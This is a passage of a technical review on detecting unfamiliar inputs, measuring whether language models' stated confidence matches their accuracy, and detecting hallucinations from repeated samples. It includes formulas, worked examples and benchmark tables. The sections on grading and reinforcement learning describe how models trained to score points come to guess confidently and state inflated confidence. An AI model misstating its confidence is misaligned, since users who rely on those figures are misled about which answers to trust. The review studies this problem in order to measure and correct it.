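Bayes' rule shows what information is missing. If α is the share of incoming inputs that are unfamiliar, the odds that an input x is unfamiliar are:

p(unfamiliar | x) / p(familiar | x) = [α / (1 − α)] × [p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)]

We can estimate p(x | familiar) from familiar training data, but not α or p(x | unfamiliar), so every detector relies on some assumption about unfamiliar inputs. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik defend methods that make this assumption explicit by comparing an input's likelihood under a model of familiar data with its likelihood under a model of a stand-in for the outliers. The comparison between a fine-tuned language model and its base model works this way, with the base model as the stand-in.

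Even the estimate of p(x | familiar) depends on how finely the model divides up the data. Li and colleagues imagine training data split evenly between photographs of dogs and cats, with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. The average dog breed is then 100 times rarer than the average cat breed, so a model that tracks breeds would score dogs as much less familiar than cats. That doesn't help someone who wants to detect animals other than dogs and cats.

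Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied whether any algorithm could overcome the missing information. Let D be a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and let R_D(h) be the average loss of a detector h on that mixture. An algorithm A receives a sample S of n familiar examples. Detection is learnable for a set of mixtures if some algorithm satisfies the following condition for every D in the set:

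E[R_D(A(S)) − inf_h R_D(h)] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) → 0 as n grows

The term inf_h R_D(h) is the lowest loss any available detector could achieve. The condition requires the algorithm to approach this loss as the amount of familiar data grows, whatever unfamiliar inputs the mixture contains.

Fang and colleagues proved that this is impossible if the set includes every possible mixture. The difficulty comes from inputs that could be either familiar or unfamiliar. Suppose one kind of blurred photograph makes up 10% of familiar inputs and 30% of unfamiliar ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, it is best to accept these photographs when α, the share of all inputs that are unfamiliar, is below 25% and flag them when it is above. But an algorithm trained only on familiar data can't learn either the 30% or α.

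Detection can remain unlearnable even if no input could be both familiar and unfamiliar, because unfamiliar inputs might lie anywhere in the gaps between a finite set of training examples. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that a known minimum distance between the two groups solves this problem. Suppose inputs are single numbers, and unfamiliar values are always more than 1 away from familiar ones. A training example at 4.2 then rules out unfamiliar values between 3.2 and 5.2, so a detector can safely accept that range. As examples accumulate, the accepted ranges cover more of the familiar data. No fixed number of examples is enough for every familiar distribution, unless the familiar data are also known to fit within a region of limited size.

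Consistent with this, Fang and colleagues found that detection is learnable for images when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both category and style. They advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis to AUROC and again found that detection is learnable in some cases and impossible in others. The theory fits the benchmark results, in which inputs far from the familiar ones are much easier to detect than near ones. However, an engineer can't check whether inputs that haven't arrived yet will be far enough from the familiar ones.

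### How far pretraining and known outliers help

Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining improves detection. On ImageNet-OOD, confidence scores missed 77% to 82% of unfamiliar images with ResNet-50, but 45% to 56% with a very large version of DINOv2, which was pretrained on internet-scale data. Even with DINOv2's features, the oracle's AUROC stayed below 0.95.

Some of the benefit may come from pretraining on the same categories that later count as unfamiliar. The ImageNet-OOD photographs come from a larger collection, ImageNet-21K, and Li and colleagues found much better detection in models pretrained on it. Such pretraining helps if a deployed system will mostly encounter common objects, but it helps less with objects that were rare or absent in the pretraining data.

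A model that classifies familiar images more accurately is not reliably better at detecting unfamiliar ones. *One Model, Many Behaviors* found that, across 56 versions of ResNet-50, average detection improved with accuracy up to 76%, the accuracy of the standard version, and declined slightly beyond that.

Pretraining also seems to help much more with images from another domain than with new categories in the same domain. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) used eight benchmarks in which all the familiar images came from a single domain. A teacher model, meant to guide the training of narrower models, was also tested directly as a detector. It missed only 1% of images from other domains but 81% of images from new categories in the same domain, which share the familiar images' visual style. The study describes this second case as largely unsolved. A narrowly deployed system could easily face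 it, for instance when a factory camera records a new kind of defect.

Developers who know what kinds of outlier to expect can train a detector on labeled examples. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), which describes its work as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument, measured how much this can help. Its linear classifier, trained on labeled outliers, used measurements of how a network's internal representation changed when parts of the network were disturbed. Across 19 tests on images, text and documents, the classifier reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00. Detectors fitted only to familiar data did about as well at telling house numbers from familiar images of animals and vehicles. In most of the harder tests they trailed the classifier by 0.02 to 0.10, but the gap reached 0.29 on newsgroup posts about Mac hardware.

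The network therefore often contained the information needed for detection, and labeled outliers made that information usable. But Balachandran's classifier was trained on the same kinds of outlier it was tested on. Such training can transfer poorly. Li and colleagues' "something else" category, trained on cups, worked for bottles but failed for hamsters. Hodge and colleagues likewise say that detectors trained on labeled outliers tend to do better if the labeled data are complete and relevant.

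Balachandran also found that a badly built benchmark can make a detector look much worse than it is. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on a set of scanned documents, well below guessing. The benchmark labeled memos as unfamiliar, although both the model and the detector had learned from memos. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. A check of 24 standard image benchmarks found no such mistakes, so they are unlikely to explain poor detection in general. The check did not include benchmarks as large as the ones Li and colleagues used.

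### Judging detectors by the errors they catch

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some of a model's errors. Guérin and colleagues simulated such a detector by using the known origin of each test image to flag every unfamiliar image and accept every familiar one. They paired each of three familiar datasets with nine unfamiliar ones: three with new categories, three with familiar images that had been brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three with adversarial images, which have small changes designed to fool the classifier. They tested each pairing on two networks, for a total of 54 tests.

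When the unfamiliar images showed new categories, every warning from the perfect detector was correct, as with any semantic shift. But in at least half of these 18 tests, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, all on familiar images. It missed a larger share in the tests with altered and adversarial images, where it also flagged many images that the classifier got right.

The share of missed errors could be much higher in deployment, because unfamiliar inputs are often rarer there than in a benchmark. Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 images, of which 100 show new categories, and it misclassifies 5% of the other 9,900. It makes 595 errors, 100 on new categories and 495 on familiar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch only the 100 errors on new categories, or about 17% of the total.

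Guérin and colleagues therefore propose judging detectors by how many of the model's wrong answers they catch and how many of its right answers they reject. This requires only labeled test data and the model's predictions. When they compared six detectors this way, the ranking changed. Outside-the-Box, which flags features outside the ranges seen in training, caught the largest share of errors but did not have the same lead at catching unfamiliar images. Leaving out the training images that the classifier got wrong raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of its warnings that were correct stayed at 68%. Some later work has adopted error-based measures, and *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) uses them as its main basis for comparing detectors.

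*One Model, Many Behaviors* shows how much the choice of target matters. The table gives the AUROC of three scores over the paper's 56 networks. The third, GRAM, checks whether relationships between a network's internal activations stay within the ranges seen in training.

| Score | Wrong vs. right answers, familiar images | Unfamiliar images vs. familiar ones answered correctly | Unfamiliar images vs. familiar ones answered wrongly |
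|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

GRAM was good at detecting unfamiliar images but did no better than chance at finding errors on familiar ones. Maximum softmax often failed to separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the network had misclassified. This is a weakness in a detector of unfamiliar images, but it matters little if the aim is to catch errors, because both kinds of image should trigger a warning.

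In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested several monitors on a system that locates people in photographs. The monitors were meant to reject images in which the system was likely to miss someone. Without a monitor, the system found 64.3% of the people. In the images that the monitors accepted, it found 65.1% to 65.5% with monitors based on unfamiliarity, and 84.5% with a monitor trained on labeled examples of the system's own misses. All the monitors had a false-alarm rate of 5%, but these figures don't show how many images each one rejected in total.

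The trained monitor lost most of its advantage on unfamiliar images, such as cartoons, tattoos and scenes in bad weather. With the trained monitor, the system found an average of 34.2% of the people in the accepted images, compared with 32.8% with a nearest-neighbour monitor. The nearest-neighbour monitor did better on sketches and handmade objects. A failure predictor learns from past failures, so it can also be unprepared for new conditions.

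An unfamiliarity check is therefore still useful alongside a failure predictor. It needs no examples of past failures, and its warning is always justified when it correctly flags a new category. But the evidence doesn't support relying on it alone, particularly where most errors occur on familiar inputs.

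## Measuring whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy

Checks for unfamiliar inputs miss errors on familiar ones. People can use a model's confidence to catch some of these errors if wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones. Confidence is more useful if it is calibrated, because people can then read it as the probability that an answer is correct.

### Three measures of calibration

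Suppose a model gives n answers. Let pᵢ be its confidence in answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The calibration gap is the average confidence minus the accuracy:

gap = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence, but the two can cancel out. If a model gives half its answers at 90% and half at 30%, and gets 60% of each half right, the gap is zero although both numbers are wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by sorting the answers into bins of similar confidence and averaging the size of the gap in each bin:

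ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) |p̄_b − ȳ_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, p̄_b is their average confidence and ȳ_b is their accuracy. In the example, the ECE is 0.30. The result depends on how researchers draw the bins, and the studies below use five to eleven bins.

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, needs no bins:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The calibration gap is the difference between a model's average confidence and its accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between its confidence in each answer and the result, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Zero is the best value for both. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and six are right. The gap is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. Each right answer contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one contributes 0.9² = 0.81, so the Brier score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. If the model had stated 60%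 confidence each time, the gap would be 0 and the Brier score would be (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24.

The Brier score is best when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. If that chance is q and the model states p, the expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only when p = q. The second depends on how often the model is right, whatever confidence it states. A perfectly calibrated model scores about 0.05 if each answer has a 95% chance of being right, but 0.24 if each has a 60% chance. Two models' Brier scores can therefore differ because of their accuracy as well as their calibration.

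### Why calibration is not enough

A model can be perfectly calibrated even when its confidence scores don't help identify which of its answers are wrong. The table shows four ways of assigning confidence to the same ten answers, six of which are right. AUROC is the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence, with ties counted as half.

| Stated confidence | Gap | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
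|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% for five (four right), 40% for five (two right) | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 99% for the six right, 90% for the four wrong | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

The second row is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use it to decide which answers to check. The fourth row is badly overconfident, yet a 95% confidence threshold would catch every error. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a predictor that always reports the base rate. In its simulated credit market, 21% of companies default, so a model that gives every company a 21% chance of default is calibrated but doesn't separate sound companies from failing ones.

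A small sample can make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. If a model is 60% confident in each of ten answers and each has exactly a 60% chance of being right, it will get exactly six right only about a quarter of the time, so its measured ECE will usually be above zero. Dai and colleagues saw this effect with a version of calibration error that also checks subgroups, where even the true probabilities had a positive error at every sample size they tried.

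### Where confidence comes from

A language model computes a probability for each token it might write next. If it answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the probability of that letter can serve as its confidence. The other common measure of confidence is the number the model gives when asked how likely its answer is to be right. Stated confidence works with any chatbot, including those from the many companies that do not give users access to token probabilities.

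Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic graders prefer. This later training can distort the token probabilities. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared base and further-trained versions of open-weight models from five developers. Instruction tuning worsened ECE in most model families. Many of the tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question, whether or not it was right. Mistral's models were an exception.

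Models trained to reason at length differed by developer. The probabilities of gpt-oss and Magistral collapsed in the same way, but those of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, whose written reasoning covers several options, stayed more spread out. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this but could not test it because the developers have not disclosed the training details.

Training that rewards only correct answers may make a model overconfident. Suppose a model answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and these are also the chances that each answer is right. If a correct answer earns one point, the model averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points per question, but it would average 0.60 by always answering A. Training therefore pushes the model's probability of answering A towards 100%, even though A is right only 60% of the time. *Position* (2026), a paper on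 making language models more self-consistent, cites evidence that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, can make calibration worse.

In a second experiment, Müller and colleagues looked at long answers. Their full study covered 685,000 responses from up to 20 models on seven datasets, ranging from simple arithmetic to expert-level science. They tested four signals on the same responses:

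- The confidence that the model stated clustered at a few high values. In instruction-tuned models it had no correlation with accuracy.
- The probability of "true", when the model had to judge its own answer, was close to 100% for many models regardless of whether the answer was right.
- A product of the confidence in each token shrank towards zero, because long answers multiply so many numbers. A thousand tokens at 99% each give a product of about 0.004%.
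- The share of ten sampled responses that agreed on the final answer was well calibrated across models and datasets.

Agreement was the only signal of the four that worked. However, it requires the model to answer each question ten times, and it fails when the model repeats the same mistake. The questions also had short final answers that are easy to compare, unlike essays or medical summaries.

### Tests of stated confidence

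The models in that study had at most 70 billion parameters. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that larger commercial models can do better. Its benchmark, ConfidenceBench, has 200 multiple-choice questions, which the researchers keep private so that developers can't train on them. Fifty are about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up if someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down. Fifty require precise calculation, and fifty ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The last fifty ask for something practically unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a given day.

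Fifteen models answered every question three times and stated the probability that each answer was right. Guessing randomly among four options and stating 25% confidence each time gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103. One human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than random guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

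A model that falls below that baseline can still express confidence that is informative. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.191 and got 67% of its answers right. Stating 67% every time would have given it a worse score of 0.22, so its varying confidence carried some information. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was right 55% of the time, would have improved from 0.367 to about 0.25 by always stating 55%. Larger models generally scored better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models did not always score better than older ones, and Flash-Lite was among Google's most recent.

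Developers have since replaced all 15 models. The table shows that results for some of their successors depend heavily on the task. It also includes Gemini 3.1 Pro for comparison.

| Task | Model | Average stated confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts | Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 97% | −0.08 |
| Reading charts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 97% | +0.01 |
| Reading charts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 84% | +0.14 |
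| Resolving open conjectures | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% | +0.51 |

The chart results come from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026). Sánchez, who works at the company Toryx, also gave models a folder of financial documents and asked questions that required several linked look-ups. When a question required five look-ups and the folder contained many irrelevant files, accuracy ranged from 38% to 71%, and Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

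The last row is from Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and to state a probability for each. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The stated probabilities implied about 54 solutions. The model solved nine, so its forecast was poor, although solving nine open conjectures is a remarkable mathematical result. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time.

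The model's ranking of the problems was much better than its stated probabilities, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher (24%), compared with 5 of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician could use this ranking to choose which problems to try first. But nine successes are few, and some relied on the same proof technique. Predicting the outcome of a long research effort also differs from judging an answer the model has already given.

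A model that scores well on one test of calibration can do badly on another. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of whether models can identify a teenager's writing, Gemini 3.1 Pro stated higher confidence when it was wrong than when it was right. Fable 5's confidence correlated weakly with correctness (0.12), and GPT-5.6 Sol's showed no correlation. But *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that when models graded other texts, newer models' stated confidence fitted their judgments better than older models' did.

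Questions about future events are a useful check because the answers can't be in the training data. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don’t Know?* (2025) tested five models on 300 prediction-market questions that resolved after the models' training. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.120. GPT-5.2, set to reason at great length, was about as accurate but had an ECE of 0.395. Only one of the five models had a better Brier score than it would have gotten by always giving the base rate.

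### Hard questions and different answers

Part of this variation comes from how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 older models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. But they were overconfident on hard sets, such as logic puzzles from a law school admission test, and most were underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia. The average gap of nine points therefore depends as much on the mix of questions as on the models.

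To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, Michael and colleagues told each model a person's sex and an age the person had already reached. The model had to guess the age at death and state the chance that its guess was within a given number of years. The researchers took the true chance from US life tables. On average, the models put the chance of being within one year at 34%, when it was actually 10%, and the chance of being within 20 years at 81%, when it was actually 92%.

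People show the same pattern. A simple explanation is that confidence tracks difficulty only imprecisely, so it falls too little on hard questions and rises too little on easy ones. The five reasoning models in the study adjusted their confidence much better than the others, with an average correlation of 0.94 between confidence and the true chance, compared with 0.48 for the rest.

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence depends on the answer, using ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models. When they reworded the instructions but kept the question the same, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question", confidence barely changed, as it should. But when they sampled ten answers to each question, confidence also barely changed between answers that meant different things. On a set of science questions,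 stated confidence differed by only about 3 percentage points more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. Sequence likelihood, which is based on token probabilities, did better, at 17 points.

If two answers contradict each other, at most one is right, so a method should often assign them very different confidence. A method that ignores the answer can still score well on the usual measures if its confidence tracks how hard each question is. Xia and colleagues simulated one that used only each question's difficulty, and it reached an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Such a method could help a user decide which questions to send to an expert, but not which of two answers to the same question to trust.

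### How grading can reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that common ways of grading models encourage confident errors. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Developers who train and select models for high scores will therefore tend to get models that guess when unsure.

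One proposal is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If t is 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so guessing raises the expected score only if q − 3(1 − q) > 0, where q is the chance of being right. This holds when q is above 75%.

Leaderboards still often rank models by accuracy. Scale AI does so for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, although it also publishes each model's calibration error and stresses its importance.

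*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of such grading in training. The experiment used a small Llama model and questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, along with relevant Wikipedia passages. When only told to abstain if unsure, the model abstained on about 36% of the questions. After reinforcement learning with one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, it abstained on fewer than 0.1%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 43% to 50%, but wrong answers also rose, from 37% to 50% of all questions.

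This supports the claim about guessing. The link to stated confidence is less direct, because a benchmark that doesn't score stated confidence rewards neither honest nor dishonest statements of it. Grading incentives also don't explain why models are underconfident on easy questions. That underconfidence fits better with the idea that confidence is an imprecise measure of difficulty.

### Correcting confidence after training

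Temperature scaling is the simplest remedy. It divides every logit by the same number T before softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Values of T above 1 make the probabilities more even, and values below 1 make them more extreme. Engineers choose the T that best fits a set of labeled examples kept out of training. The most probable answer stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers and always assigns 95% probability to its choice, but is right on only 80% of the labeled examples. The two logits differ by 2.94. Dividing both by 2.12 reduces the difference to 1.39, which corresponds to 80%. If the model then receives harder questions and produces the same logits but is right only 60% of the time, its adjusted confidence will still be 80%, and the method will not detect the change.

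One temperature may not suit two subjects. In Michael and colleagues' study, a temperature fitted to the hard logic puzzles would lower the models' confidence, making their underconfidence on the easy science trivia worse. Stated confidence has a similar weakness. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that a model's assessment of its own answers can be informative on familiar data but become less so when the data change.

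Rescaling also does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Xia and colleagues tested Platt scaling, which shifts confidence as well as scaling it. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, it reduced the average ECE of token-based confidence from 0.39 to 0.28, but AUROC stayed at 0.84. On the science questions, AUROC stayed at 0.68 and ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Müller and colleagues add that rescaling can't repair collapsed probabilities. If a model gives nearly every answer 100%, the scores no longer contain the information needed to tell the answers apart.

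### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers can instead include calibration in the reward during reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer and a confidence c, and a grader sets z to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the reward used by one such method, RLCR:

reward = z − (c − z)²

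The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and the model's stated confidence, c. A right answer at 90% confidence gets a reward of 0.99. A wrong answer gets −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%. If an answer has probability q of being right, its expected reward is q² − (c − q)², which is highest when c = q, where it equals q². Because q² increases with q, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combination of correctness reward and confidence penalty for this reason.

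In practice, the model learns only from the confidence values it writes during training. If it almost always writes 90% or 95%, it gets little feedback on values like 40%. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that on programming tasks, models trained with RLCR or another calibration method still used only a few confidence values, and used the same ones for right and wrong answers. The paper argues that changing the reward can't solve this as long as the model writes its confidence as a number in text, and proposes reading confidence out of the network in a form that training can adjust directly.

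Zhang and colleagues measured confidence from token probabilities instead of asking the model to write a number. Their method, CalibraRL, gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, then subtracts half of (c − z)², where c is the average token probability. It also rewards abstaining when the model's other attempts at the same question are mostly wrong. Across two small models and three sets of questions, training reduced average expected calibration error (ECE) by 31%. On Natural Questions, the Llama model's ECE fell from 0.318 to 0.193.

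That is still a large error, and part of the improvement may come from the model answering fewer questions, because Zhang and colleagues measured ECE only on answered questions. After training, the Llama model abstained on about 61% of Natural Questions, up from 36%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 43% to 69%. That increase brings accuracy closer to confidence even if confidence doesn't fall.

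Some of the learned behaviour carried over to other sets of questions. The table shows the same Llama model's share of right answers minus its share of wrong ones, counting abstentions as zero.

| Training | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| None, instructions only | −9.1 | −11.6 |
| CalibraRL on TriviaQA | 9.7 | −1.4 |
| CalibraRL on the same set | 14.4 | 5.1 |

TriviaQA and Natural Questions consist mostly of single factual questions, while HotpotQA requires combining facts from several documents. Training on TriviaQA helped on both other sets, but on HotpotQA the model still gave more wrong answers than right ones. All three sets contain English questions answered from Wikipedia, so the change of domain was mild. Zhang and colleagues did not report ECE for the transferred models, so it is unclear whether calibration carried over.

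Reducing a model's calibration error doesn't necessarily make its probabilities consistent with each other. *Rethinking LLM Confidence* found that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time, and that common ways of reducing calibration error left these contradictions unchanged. Training that directly penalised the contradictions did better than training on the Brier score, including on questions unlike those used in training.

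## Detecting unsupported answers from repeated samples and token signals

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. If a question has one right answer and the model gives three different ones, at least two are wrong. Several diagnostics turn this disagreement into a score, building on a signal that Müller and colleagues found to be well calibrated when token probabilities and stated confidence were not.

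Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tried to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked the same question about the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answered KRAS G12D.

### Semantic entropy

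The method starts by having the model answer the question ten times. A second program then groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. For example, "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" go into one group. Finally, the method computes the entropy of the split, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each group's share of the answers.

Suppose the ten answers to one question split 8-1-1 and the answers to another split 4-3-3:

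- 8-1-1: 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.92 bits
- 4-3-3: 0.4 × 1.32 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 = 1.57 bits

Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0 bits, and ten answers with different meanings have an entropy of 3.32 bits. A detector with a threshold of 1 bit would accept the first set and flag the second. The standard version weights each group of answers that share a meaning by the model's token probabilities. The version above only counts the answers in each group, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it worked about as well.

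Without the grouping step, ten phrasings of one correct answer would also give 3.32 bits. But the program can group answers incorrectly. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the program put these in separate groups, and the detector flagged a correct answer.

The original tests covered six models, all now several generations old, and five sets of questions on subjects from trivia to biomedicine. Semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.79. Asking the model whether its answer was true reached 0.70, while entropy over exact wordings and a classifier trained on the model's internal state each reached 0.69. The classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset.

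### Checking a long answer piece by piece

Two correct biographies of the same person may contain different claims, so Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. The original model answered every question three more times, and the researchers computed the entropy over those answers and the claim. This worked better than simply asking the model about each claim, but it requires generating many more answers, such as 42 for a biography with seven claims and two questions per claim.

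SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, has the model write the whole passage several more times. A second program then estimates the probability that each new version contradicts each sentence of the original, and a sentence's score is the average of its estimates. If the estimated probabilities for "She was born in Leeds" are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 across five versions, the sentence scores 0.70. A reader can then check the high-scoring sentences instead of the whole passage.

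One part of *SelfCheck-Eval* (2026) replaces the second program with word counts. It pools the original response with the resampled ones and estimates each word's probability as (count + 1) / (total words + number of distinct words). Suppose the pool has 500 words, 200 of them distinct. A place name that appears six times has an estimated probability of 7/700, or 1%. One that appears only once, in the original, has a probability of 2/700, or about 0.3%, so the method treats it as more suspicious. The method also pools the counts of words with very similar meanings. This needs little computation, but word counts alone can't distinguish "she won the prize" from "she never won the prize" if "never" is common elsewhere in the text.

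### How the methods compare now

Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, compared 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming. Averaged over seven measures and four small models, the two best methods for direct answers were Deg and EigV, which both compare every pair of sampled answers. If w_ij is the similarity of answers i and j, from 0 to 1, and there are m answers, then:

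Deg = 1 − (1/m²) Σ_i Σ_j w_ij

With all-or-nothing similarity, the 8-1-1 split scores 1 − (64 + 1 + 1)/100 = 0.34 and the 4-3-3 split scores 0.66. Graded similarity can also count "1998" and "1 October 1998" as partly agreeing. EigV uses the same similarities to estimate the number of distinct meanings, so with all-or-nothing similarity it would give both splits a 3.

The average ranking hides large differences. The table shows each score's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones. "Sequence probability" is the probability the model assigns to a whole answer, and "self-judgment" is the probability it assigns to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true.

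| Score | Llama 3.2 3B, trivia | Qwen3 4B, trivia | Qwen3 1.7B, maths, answer only | Qwen3 1.7B, maths, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deg | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Sequence probability | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Self-judgment | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.69 |

On trivia, the scores computed from a single answer were close to useless with Llama but were the best scores with Qwen. On mathematics, the small Qwen model got nearly everything wrong when it had to answer immediately, so its samples had few correct answers to agree on. When it wrote out its reasoning first, agreement between samples became a strong signal of correctness.

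The ranking leaves out DeepSeek-V3, the only large model in the study, because Ou and colleagues could test it only with methods based on the output text. Deg's AUROC on that model was 0.57 for trivia, 0.68 for mathematics and 0.41 for programming, though the programming figure is imprecise because that test has only 164 problems. These results give little reason to expect the small-model ranking to hold for larger models.

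### Detectors that need only one answer

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) adapted two image-classifier scores to language models in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*. Choosing the next token is a classification problem with each vocabulary token as a category. The model's last layer has a list of weights w_c and sometimes a bias b_c for each token c, and computes the token's logit from the features z as w_c · z + b_c.

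The first score, fDBD, measures how far the features would have to move before another token overtook the top one:

distance to token c = |(w_top − w_c) · z + (b_top − b_c)| / ‖w_top − w_c‖

For example, a model might have two features, no biases, and weights of (2, 0) for the top token and (0, 2) for its rival. Features of (3, 1) give logits of 6 and 2 and a distance of 1.41. Features of (3, 2.6) give logits of 6 and 5.2 and a distance of only 0.28, so a small change in the features would produce a different token. The detector divides each distance by ‖z − μ‖, where z is the feature vector and μ is the average of the training features. It averages the results over rival tokens and then over the whole answer, and treats a low average as a warning. The second score, NCI, measures how closely z − μ points in the direction of the top token's weights.

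Both scores use μ, which outsiders can't compute for a model with secret training data. Liu and colleagues replaced it with the point at which the last layer's logits are as equal as possible, which can be computed from the weights alone. On a set of commonsense questions, NCI's AUROC was 0.66 with this point and 0.63 with an average taken from that dataset's training questions. They also limited fDBD to the most likely alternative tokens, because a vocabulary can have hundreds of thousands of tokens and most are irrelevant at any given step. Using the top 1,000 alternatives instead of all of them raised fDBD's AUROC from 0.68 to 0.69.

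A third difference from image classifiers is that a language model that samples at random may write a token other than the top one. fDBD needed no change to handle this, as its AUROC stayed between 0.68 and 0.69 across the usual range of randomness settings.

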